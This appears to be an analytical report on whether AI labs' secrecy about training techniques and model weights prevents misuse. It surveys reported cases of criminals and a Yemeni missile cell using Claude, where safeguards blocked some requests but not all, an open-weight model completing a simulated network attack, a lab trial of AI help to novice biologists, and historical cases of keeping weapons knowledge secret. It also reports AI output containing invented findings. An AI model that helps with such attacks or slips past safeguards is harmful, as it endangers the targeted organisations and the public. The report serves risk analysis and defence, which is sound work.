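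Leaving dangerous material out of the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect people, but other researchers trained it further on data from 110 such viruses and gave it a modest ability to work with them (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

As described earlier, RAND estimates that a crime syndicate could spend $1 million on an attack to steal a lab's weights. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation, GTG-50020, that tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The group wanted to use the model, and Anthropic reports no attempt to learn how the company had built it.

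A secret technique therefore matters only indirectly on most of these routes. The exceptions are agent software and a cheaper way to retrain finished models, which would help anyone who wants to adapt one. A secret version of agent software would add less than it might seem, because the public versions are already good. Anthropic reports that free frameworks now reproduce much of the software that a state-sponsored group built for its attacks in 2025.

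### What criminals have done with AI

Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's investigations of its own users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the programming agent Claude Code to steal data and extort money. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* puts the number of targets at 17 or more, including healthcare and emergency services. Claude analysed the stolen data to work out how much to demand from each victim, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, according to CyberInsider. Anthropic also found someone with only basic coding skills selling ransomware that AI had written.

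The table separates the criminal cases from those with links to a state. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for the groups.

| Case | Who was behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Criminal | Attacks on at least 17 organisations |
| Ransomware sales, 2025 | Criminal | A seller with basic coding skills offered AI-written ransomware |
| Remote-work fraud, 2025 | Linked to North Korea | IT workers used AI to expand a fraudulent employment scheme |
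| GTG-1002, 2025 | State-sponsored, Chinese | AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets, and a few of the intrusions succeeded |
| GTG-20006, 2026 | Linked to the Russian state | Espionage against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| GTG-50014, 2026 | Criminal, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | Large data thefts, one of which exposed about 200 customers of a single software company |
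| GTG-50020, 2026 | Criminal | Attacks on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days |
| GTG-50029, 2026 | One politically motivated hacker | Theft of about 140,000 records, some with people's political opinions |
| GTG-15001, 2026 | Commercial fraud | More than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 users of dating apps in two weeks |

In most of these cases AI made a familiar crime faster or larger. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, and that AI doesn't yet get attackers into well-maintained systems. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude's output included exaggerated findings and some invented results, so people had to check it.

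OpenAI similarly reported in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to their old methods to work faster, and were not getting new offensive abilities from its models. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime describes AI making fraud more convincing and easier to run in many languages.

Anthropic's more recent and less reassuring view is that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. GTG-50029, who worked alone, is a good example. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised the work of their AI agents, and no longer in technical skill. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 percent of the accounts used AI to write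 malware or other attack tools. These are only the users Anthropic caught, and more careful ones may behave differently.

Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse in the September report involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest.

Company reports probably understate the use of open-weight models, because people can run these models without the companies seeing. In a rare documented case, Google reported in November 2025 that APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, had used malware that sent requests to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models while attacking a computer. If a state's hackers find a free model good enough, criminals presumably will too.

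### What terrorists have done with AI

The public evidence on terrorism is much thinner, and much of it concerns propaganda. In 2024 supporters of Islamic State published news bulletins with AI-generated presenters, and Europol's 2025 report on terrorism describes extremists using generative AI to make and spread their material. Individuals have also used AI to plan attacks. In May 2025 a bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI called the attack terrorism, and US authorities said the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. People could find such information before chatbots existed, so it's unclear how much difference AI made.

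In a more advanced case, Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 kilometres, and a third family of missiles. The members used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, since within hours the members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built simulation software that works without Claude.

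Anthropic doesn't say which organisation the cell belonged to. The Houthis, whom the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, control most of northern Yemen, so a connection is plausible. They have an army and years of experience with missiles, so they are a poor guide to what a small terrorist cell could do. The cell already had hardware and expertise, and it used Claude in place of software engineers.

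Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could let terrorists carry out attacks that only great powers could once manage. The Yemen case is a small step in that direction, but there is no comparable public case involving biological weapons. Anthropic's September report describes five users whose biological research worried the company. All were working scientists, several with state support, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

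The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because a careful group would hide its purpose or run a model on its own hardware. But there is also reason to expect terrorists to be behind criminals in using AI. A thief can steal data and collect a ransom from his computer, while someone who wants to kill many people usually has to build something.

### Does AI help beginners in a laboratory?

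To make a biological weapon, a terrorist group would have to do laboratory work as well as read about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with such work. The researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks to learn skills of the kind needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that is common in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

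The study mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. AI users did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, though chance could explain the difference. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of AI users reached the step. When the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, AI appeared to multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

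So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. At the top of the estimated range for the three core tasks, AI would multiply the success rate by 2.35, so about 15 people in 100 would finish instead of six or seven. Most beginners would still fail, but a group could try several recruits and would need only one to succeed.

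The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants did the steps as separate, partly simplified tasks. It was harder in other ways, because everyone worked alone and for only four hours a day. Participants may also have used AI badly. They had only four hours of training with it, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

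The trial can't show what later models would do. The 2025 models often gave people wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. A review of AI and biosecurity by Chan and colleagues describes a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, but on tasks done entirely on a computer. According to an analysis cited in the review, people overrate the tacit-knowledge barrier, because current models can accurately guide a user through rebuilding a known virus.

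Accurate instructions remove only one of the obstacles. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Still, Anthropic says that while it was sure its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, it can no longer be sure of this for its current models.

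Sophisticated users are probably a bigger worry than beginners. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. An organised group could also combine AI's advice with its members' skills and its own premises. A trial with novices working alone is therefore weak evidence of what a terrorist group with a trained biologist could do.

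### What the tests of Kimi K3 showed

Criminals can now download an AI model that sometimes completes a simulated attack by itself. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated company attack described earlier, and it finished the attack once in ten attempts. In the same preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June.

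The evaluators concluded that the model can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. Most real companies would be harder targets. The test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path to the goal.

One success in ten attempts is also a very imprecise measurement, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But criminals don't need a high rate, because they can attack many companies. If the rate were 10 percent, ten separate attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

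Kimi K3 was weaker at writing new attacks. In the browser test described earlier, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, it never gained full control of its target. The test also measures partial progress, and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. For now, Kimi K3 is therefore probably a bigger danger to small firms with old, unpatched systems than to a large bank. UK AISI planned to run its standard cyber tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public.

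Kimi K3 also illustrates how a lab's progress can reach criminals indirectly. If Moonshot trained it partly on data from Claude Fable 5, as US agencies say, a free model now has some of the ability that came from Anthropic's private methods.

### Could a small group run its own improvement loop?

Some small groups already run simpler loops. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its malware against security products and alter it until none detected it. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates, had agents search for unknown flaws in network equipment and test attacks on the group's own copies of that equipment. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. In both loops, as in AlphaEvolve, AI proposes changes and software scores them. But these two loops improve the groups' tools, not the AI model.

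A group that wanted to improve the model itself could start with a free one and use published methods. ASI-ARCH's search for better model designs would cost between $40,000 and $60,000, and DeepSeek's training of R1 cost $294,000. GTG-50020 sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data it stole from one victim, and that much money would pay for at least five training runs like R1's. Hacking also suits the kind of training used for R1, because software can check whether an attack worked.

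Such a project would be hard to spot. Kembery argued in 2024 that small and hidden models would escape rules designed for very large training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips, much as they control the materials for nuclear weapons. That could stop a terrorist group from assembling thousands of chips, but a criminal who rented a few hundred for several weeks would look like an ordinary start-up.

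Expertise is a bigger obstacle than money for a rich criminal group. DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists well over a hundred contributors, and the company had already built V3. A gang would have to recruit engineers who can earn high salaries legally, and trust them not to talk. This obstacle is probably shrinking because open-weight models can now do many coding tasks themselves. But the experiment with unpublished research questions showed that AI agents are still poor at recognising when an approach has failed, and a gang without experienced researchers might not notice either.

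Computing power limits how far the loop could go. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys about 333,000 GPU-hours, or 38 GPUs running for a year. DeepSeek used 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training run of V3, so the group's budget would cover about an eighth of that run. A loop that trained several generations of large models would cost far more. Retraining an existing model is cheaper, but nobody has shown that small groups can keep improving one for many rounds. Sakana AI's published gains, for example, came from only two rounds.

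The group would also have to do better than it could by waiting for free models to improve. In the simulated network attack, the best open-weight model went from step 11 to step 17 within a few weeks this summer, and criminals can now download it for free. A private loop makes sense only if it produces something that free models won't offer soon, such as an ability that their developers avoid. It would make more sense if companies stopped publishing strong models.

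A loop aimed at biological weapons would be much harder to run, because only laboratory experiments can show whether a design works. Each experiment takes time, materials and practical skills that most of the trial's participants failed to learn in eight weeks. Automation could help a group that already had a well-equipped laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe three tests in which instructions written by an OpenAI model correctly directed a robot to assemble DNA. But a group would have to get such equipment and use it unnoticed, so a private improvement loop is much more realistic for hackers than for bioterrorists.

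A leaked technique would change these sums less than its power suggests. Suppose it made all training ten times as efficient. With $1 million, the group could then train a model like V3 once, but V3 has been free to download since December 2024. The leak would help more with retraining. A $294,000 job would cost about $29,000, which even a small criminal crew might be able to pay. A cheap and simple way to give finished models new abilities would therefore probably be the lab secret most useful to criminals.

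## Has secrecy kept dangerous knowledge from such groups before?

No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, and the group with the largest known biological weapons programme failed to hurt anyone with it. Secrecy deserves less credit for this than one might expect. In the best-documented cases, skilled outsiders usually worked out, bought or stole the secret knowledge, and many who still failed lacked rare materials or practical skill. However, these cases are famous partly because the secrets came out, and nobody knows how many other secrets were kept.

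### Szilard's campaign, 1939–40

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction would follow, and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted his colleagues to keep results on chain reactions from Germany. Under this plan, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), they would still send papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately.

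Leading physicists in America and Britain agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. The French doubted that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual pact, and they needed credit for discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. They had also read an American news release that wrongly implied the key result was already public. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

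A second attempt succeeded in June 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided what to withhold. The editors of *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, feared that German scientists would use the research to build a bomb, according to APS News (2024). The journal printed many of the withheld papers in 1946.

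One secret from that spring was Enrico Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He thought secrecy absurd but agreed to keep the figure to himself. German scientists later made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

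This is good evidence that scientists can keep something useful from a capable enemy. But the idea of a chain reaction was already public, so they were protecting only a number. The secret lasted because the Germans made a mistake of their own, and Germany never spent enough on a bomb to come close to building one.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing fission research. He concluded from this that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Spies inside the American project later gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, and it tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the first American test.

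### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to learn how much protection secrecy still gave. It asked two physicists with recent doctorates to design a bomb from published sources alone. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The laboratory let them communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' facial expressions couldn't reveal when they were on the right track.

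They finished at the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes secret government records, one of them later recalled a Livermore weapons designer telling them that their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), takes the official finding to be that essentially no secrets remained in designing nuclear weapons.

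That conclusion needs some qualification. Two Livermore reviewers' calculations disagreed with those of the young physicists, according to the Nuclear Museum, although censors have removed most of what the reviewers wrote. The physicists also had the laboratory's computers and ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. DeepSeek had a similar advantage once OpenAI had shown that o1 worked.

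In any case, nuclear material was a much bigger barrier for terrorists than knowledge. Designing a bomb was cheap compared with making the plutonium for it. The experiment's planners estimated that a country would need $60 million (roughly $600 million in today's money) to build the plutonium plants, plus several hundred employees and $10 million a year to run them. A terrorist group could hardly build such plants in secret, so it would have to buy or steal the material, which governments guard and count.

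### The A. Q. Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got past that barrier by taking the means to make the material. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for a bomb, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then his network was also selling centrifuge technology abroad. Its customers eventually included Iran, North Korea and Libya.

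Libya bought complete centrifuges, parts for thousands more, and drawings of a nuclear bomb. It had no bomb when it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts. It had managed to assemble only a few centrifuges. Libya told international inspectors that it had nobody competent to evaluate the bomb drawings and would have had to ask the supplier for help.

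An oil-rich government therefore had the secret on paper and couldn't use it. A terrorist group would have had even more trouble. Khan's known customers were all governments. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists did meet Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in August 2001, but there is no public evidence that al-Qaeda ever obtained enough material for a bomb.

### Public-key cryptography

Cryptography resembles AI more closely, because the secret was a mathematical method that anyone with a computer could use. Until the 1970s, the US government classified the most advanced techniques. The field belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

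The most important secret was public-key cryptography, which now protects payments and passwords across the internet. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had always needed to agree on a secret key first. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, proposed that each person could instead publish one key, which anybody could use to lock a message, and keep private a second key that unlocks it. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits the three with the discovery.

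Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, knew nothing of this when they published the same idea in 1976. Three researchers at MIT described a working system a year later. Secrecy had kept GCHQ about six years ahead on the idea and two to four years ahead on the methods. GCHQ said nothing publicly until 1997, two decades after both the idea and a working system had been published.

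GCHQ also gained little from its lead. Ellis later told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did", according to *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019). Academics and companies had turned the method into products, which GCHQ could not do while keeping it secret.

The American authorities made only half-hearted attempts to stop the academics. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the IEEE, an engineers' association, that publishing articles on cryptography might break arms export laws. The IEEE held its symposium anyway, though professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to have their universities' legal backing. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that the government took no action, and that the NSA's director denied trying to suppress the research, citing a Senate committee's finding that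 Meyer had acted on his own. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices, but it withdrew both orders within months.

Ordinary people got strong encryption much later than researchers did. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released free encryption software called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad despite export controls. Diffie and Hellman's paper had been public for fifteen years by then, so secrecy can't explain most of the delay. Few people had owned a computer, and nobody had given them encryption software that was easy to use. Today criminals and terrorists get strong encryption from the same phone apps as everyone else.

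### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu affects ferrets much as it affects people, and the groups wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended removing important details from both papers because it was worried about bioterrorism and accidental releases. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back during the dispute.

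The board changed its mind at the end of March 2012. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), board members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further revision. Both papers had appeared by late June, about six months after the board first asked for cuts.

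Part of the reason was new information, which the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012) lists as clarifications in the manuscripts, advice from influenza experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information. Fouchier had explained, for instance, that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. Another reason was that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and nobody had a workable legal way to share the details with them alone.

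By the time the board got involved, it could protect only part of the secret. Fouchier had announced his main result at a conference in September 2011, so experts already knew that such a virus was possible. The methods could still have saved an imitator a lot of time, which is a reasonable argument for withholding them. But a government that wants to prevent the discovery has to act before the experiment. The day before the board announced its reversal, the US government introduced a policy under which agencies would check the research they fund for such dangers.

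There is no public evidence that anyone has used the papers to cause harm. This doesn't prove that publishing them was safe, since very few groups would have had the skill to repeat the work. A longer embargo might have made no difference to groups without that skill.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Several senior members had scientific or medical training, and they could read the same journals as anyone else. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), for which his colleagues interviewed former leaders, some of them on death row.

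The cult's biological work focused on anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin. It apparently harmed no one with either, though *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* reports ten attempts. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, thinks the most plausible explanation is that the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Its members avoided official collections of bacteria because they feared that the police could trace an order. Bleek expects that even with the right strains, they would have struggled to grow, handle and spread them.

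The cult did much better with sarin, a nerve agent. Its attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The cult's chief biologist had studied viruses and had little practice with bacteria.

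*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites scholars who don't accept that distinction and think all scientific work depends on tacit knowledge. They include the sociologist Harry Collins, who found that people need it even to use a bread machine. The two views are compatible if Aum's chemists had learned the necessary skills at university.

The cult's own secrecy also harmed it. In a summary that Wittes (2011) reprints in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig and his colleagues observe that the leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which kept it hidden but excluded other members' skills. Some exaggerated their progress to please Shoko Asahara, the cult's founder. When the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about them.

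Published science was therefore not enough for a rich and determined group, and keeping it secret would have changed little. The failures are only partly reassuring, because Aum kept trying for years and Danzig's team warns that failed attempts can be a sign of later success.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, but it is a much weaker barrier. A bomb needs roughly as much nuclear material today as it did decades ago, while the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year. Governments can monitor the few places that make plutonium, but GPUs are harder to monitor because they have many lawful uses and anyone with a credit card can rent some.

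The other barriers differ even more between a group that wants to build a frontier model and a group that already has one.

| Barrier | Where it worked | For a group building a frontier model | For a group with a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Nuclear weapons | High, because training takes thousands of chips | Low for hacking; still high for nuclear weapons |
| A missing detail | Fermi's carbon measurement | Moderate, and falling as AI agents test more variants | None, because the model already contains it |
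| Tacit knowledge | Libya's bomb drawings, Aum's biology | High, but falling as AI does more engineering | Low for hacking; higher for laboratory work |
| Fear of the police | Aum's dismantled facilities | Some, if the group has to assemble many chips | Low while it works privately on rented or owned hardware |

A lab's research methods are like Libya's bomb drawings, but a model's weights are more like PGP, because every copy works as well as the original.

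Tacit knowledge is the barrier that AI could change most. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the skill of designing nuclear weapons could partly disappear if experienced designers retired without training successors. An AI model's skills, by contrast, last as long as anybody keeps a copy of the model.

A capable model would probably have corrected some of Aum's mistakes. The cult sprayed its botulinum product around Tokyo even though it had shown no effect on mice. Its leaders might have learned from a model that the product didn't work, without relying on followers who had reason to fear Asahara. However, today's models can also be too eager to agree with their users. Secrecy would have hindered the cult less too, because its leaders could have consulted a model without trusting another person. The missile builders in Yemen used Claude much like this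 until Anthropic banned them.

But no model could have supplied the bacteria or done the work by hand. Lack of practical skill was still a real barrier for the beginners in the 2025 trial, even with AI's help. People have predicted the end of that barrier before. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* disputes the common assumption that cheaper DNA and other advances were opening biology to almost anyone. That is a good reason to be sceptical of similar claims about AI, though AI, unlike cheaper DNA, can examine a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong.

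A model can do the hacking itself, so the user doesn't need the skill. The history of biological and nuclear weapons is therefore a poor guide to cybercrime. The history of PGP encryption software is a better guide, because people could use PGP without understanding the mathematics.

AI labs can offer staged access, an option the flu researchers lacked. A hospital's security team can use a model to find weaknesses in its network without learning how the lab trained it, whereas health officials had to know what the dangerous changes in H5N1 were to watch for them.

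## Can a lab's secrecy prevent misuse, or only delay it?

Secrecy usually only delays misuse, because other companies reach the same abilities within months and some of them give their models away. But a delay can prevent particular attacks if defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited.

### The case for each answer

The main reason to think that secrecy can prevent misuse is that criminal and terrorist groups don't last forever. The police catch them, they run out of money, or the members quarrel. If a group will be able and willing to attack for only three years, and secrecy keeps the ability it needs out of reach for four, the attack never happens. In the earlier example, a group with $1 million to spend on training had to wait nearly four years longer when labs kept half of their efficiency gains secret. Withholding a model can work too, as GTG-50020's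 failed attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model showed.

However, new groups form as old ones disappear, and an ability that becomes public stays public. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that once malicious actors have powerful weights or critical algorithmic insights, it is very hard to prevent their misuse. A single release is therefore enough to end the protection that secrecy provides. The delay is also short, since open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only several months. Over ten years, a six-month delay removes 5 percent of the time in which somebody could misuse the ability.

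That percentage understates the value of the delay, because the first months are the most dangerous. Defenders have not yet seen the new attacks, and the easiest targets are still vulnerable.

The two cases also differ in their assumptions about other companies. The four-year wait applies only if nobody gives away a comparable model, so most of the disagreement is about whether anyone will.

### Which secrets block which routes

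| Route to misuse | Does hiding the technique help? | Does protecting the weights help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe to a commercial model, or steal a customer's access | No, because users don't need the technique | Only by keeping users on the lab's own service, where its safeguards apply | Stronger safeguards, identity checks, or withholding the model |
| Download an open-weight model | Only if it slows the developers who release models | No, because the developer gives them away | A decision not to release |
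| Adapt an open-weight model | Yes, if the technique makes retraining much cheaper | No | Models that resist retraining, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably |
| Steal a lab's weights | No, because the weights already contain its benefits | Yes | Fewer people and AI agents with access |
| Run a private improvement loop | Yes | Yes, if the group needs the lab's model to start from | Control over large numbers of chips |

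Keeping the technique or the weights secret does little to block the first two routes, which are the cheapest and account for most of the known criminal cases. Hiding the technique helps most against a private improvement loop, which few groups could afford. Protecting the weights is more useful, because a stolen model would immediately give a group the lab's best abilities without safeguards.

Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, graded how ready the technology for such measures is. They rated the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets "medium", meaning that each still needs significant effort. They rated controlled access and limits on open release "high", meaning that no technical obstacle remains. The measures that would block the cheapest routes are therefore the easiest to build. Companies and governments still have to agree to use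 them, and a company that gives up open release also gives up whatever it hoped to gain from it.

### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to decide whether a result is worth hiding. Publication helps both people who want to misuse the result and people who want to guard against misuse. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether attackers could have found the result anyway, and partly on whether an adequate defence is possible.

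In computer security, publication often favours defenders. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser typically tells the company, gives it about 90 days to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Silence would not guarantee safety, because criminals may already have found the flaw. Once the fix is ready, a single update removes the flaw from every computer that installs it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have applied this conclusion to their own field, where it may not hold. For instance, a company can't send out an update that stops people from believing a convincing fake voice.

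Whether secrecy prevents misuse of a self-improvement technique or only delays it depends on who would otherwise read about it. Criminals would almost certainly not have found the technique themselves, which is normally a reason for secrecy, but they also have little use for it. A rival lab could use it fully but might well have found it within months anyway. Publishing the technique would save the rival those months, and if the rival releases its model's weights, criminals would get a better model that much sooner. Most of the danger from publishing a technique comes from this indirect route.

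Defenders gain little when a lab publishes a self-improvement technique. A hospital that learns how a lab automates its experiments is no safer, because it gets no fix to install. Safety researchers gain somewhat more, since they could look for flaws in the technique, such as the risk Sakana describes that a model grading its own work will be trained on its own mistakes. Governments could use the details to judge how soon AI will have dangerous abilities.

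The framework therefore supports keeping a powerful self-improvement technique secret, but only to the extent that sharing it would speed up companies that release weights. The case for secrecy is weak if those companies are about to find the technique themselves or don't have enough chips to use it. It is strongest for a cheap way to add abilities to a finished model, because defenders would have no specific countermeasure.

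The framework gives a different result for findings about a model's abilities. If a lab discovers that its new model can break into a common type of server and tells the server's makers, they can start repairing it. A lab that hides its methods therefore has no reason to hide such findings from the people who could act on them.

### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how long defenders need to prepare and when they start. Suppose attackers get an ability L months after the leading lab does, and defenders need D months to prepare. If defenders start when the lab first has the ability, they are vulnerable for D − L months, or not at all if L is longer than D. If they learn of it only when attackers get it, they are vulnerable for the full D months however long the lab kept its secret, so the delay has postponed the harm without reducing it.

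If secrecy delays misuse by six months, a software company that needs three months to fix its product is never exposed. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace its old machines is exposed for a year, and a country that needs five years to build defences against epidemics is exposed for four and a half.

Recursive self-improvement could shorten the delay without speeding up the defences. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "adaptation lag". If everyone's research sped up and the six months became three, the hospital would be exposed for 15 months instead of 12. AI can help write the fixes faster, but the hospital still has to find the money, test the new machines and train its staff. Clymer and colleagues argue that the protection society can build depends on the time between a lab telling its government about a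 dangerous ability and malicious people getting that ability. A lab can start that period earlier by telling the government sooner, but other companies largely control when it ends.

### Project Glasswing

The best-studied case of staged access to a frontier model is Claude Mythos Preview, which is much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving selected organisations early access. The 12 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. They could use the model only to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed on 2 June.

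Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured what the first 13 firms did with it. Publicly disclosed flaws normally get an entry in a shared international list, so each firm's disclosures are easy to count. Mosk compared the 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms are a useful comparison because Anthropic had barred them from all its models since September 2025, so none could join later. Many also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems.

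Within six months, disclosures by the firms with access had risen by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or around 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of the most damaging flaws rose about two and a half times. The average firm went from publishing about four flaws a month that its own staff had found to publishing 32. When Mosk ran the same comparison for a made-up launch date a year earlier, he found no effect.

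The increase looks smaller when the participants are compared with more similar companies. Their disclosures rose by about 40 percent relative to 26 large firms outside China that were not in the programme, though that estimate is less certain. The comparison stops in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June, so it leaves out the months when the rise was largest. But part of the 120 percent increase may come from other differences between American and Chinese firms. Anthropic also chose the participants, and it picked companies with unusually good security teams.

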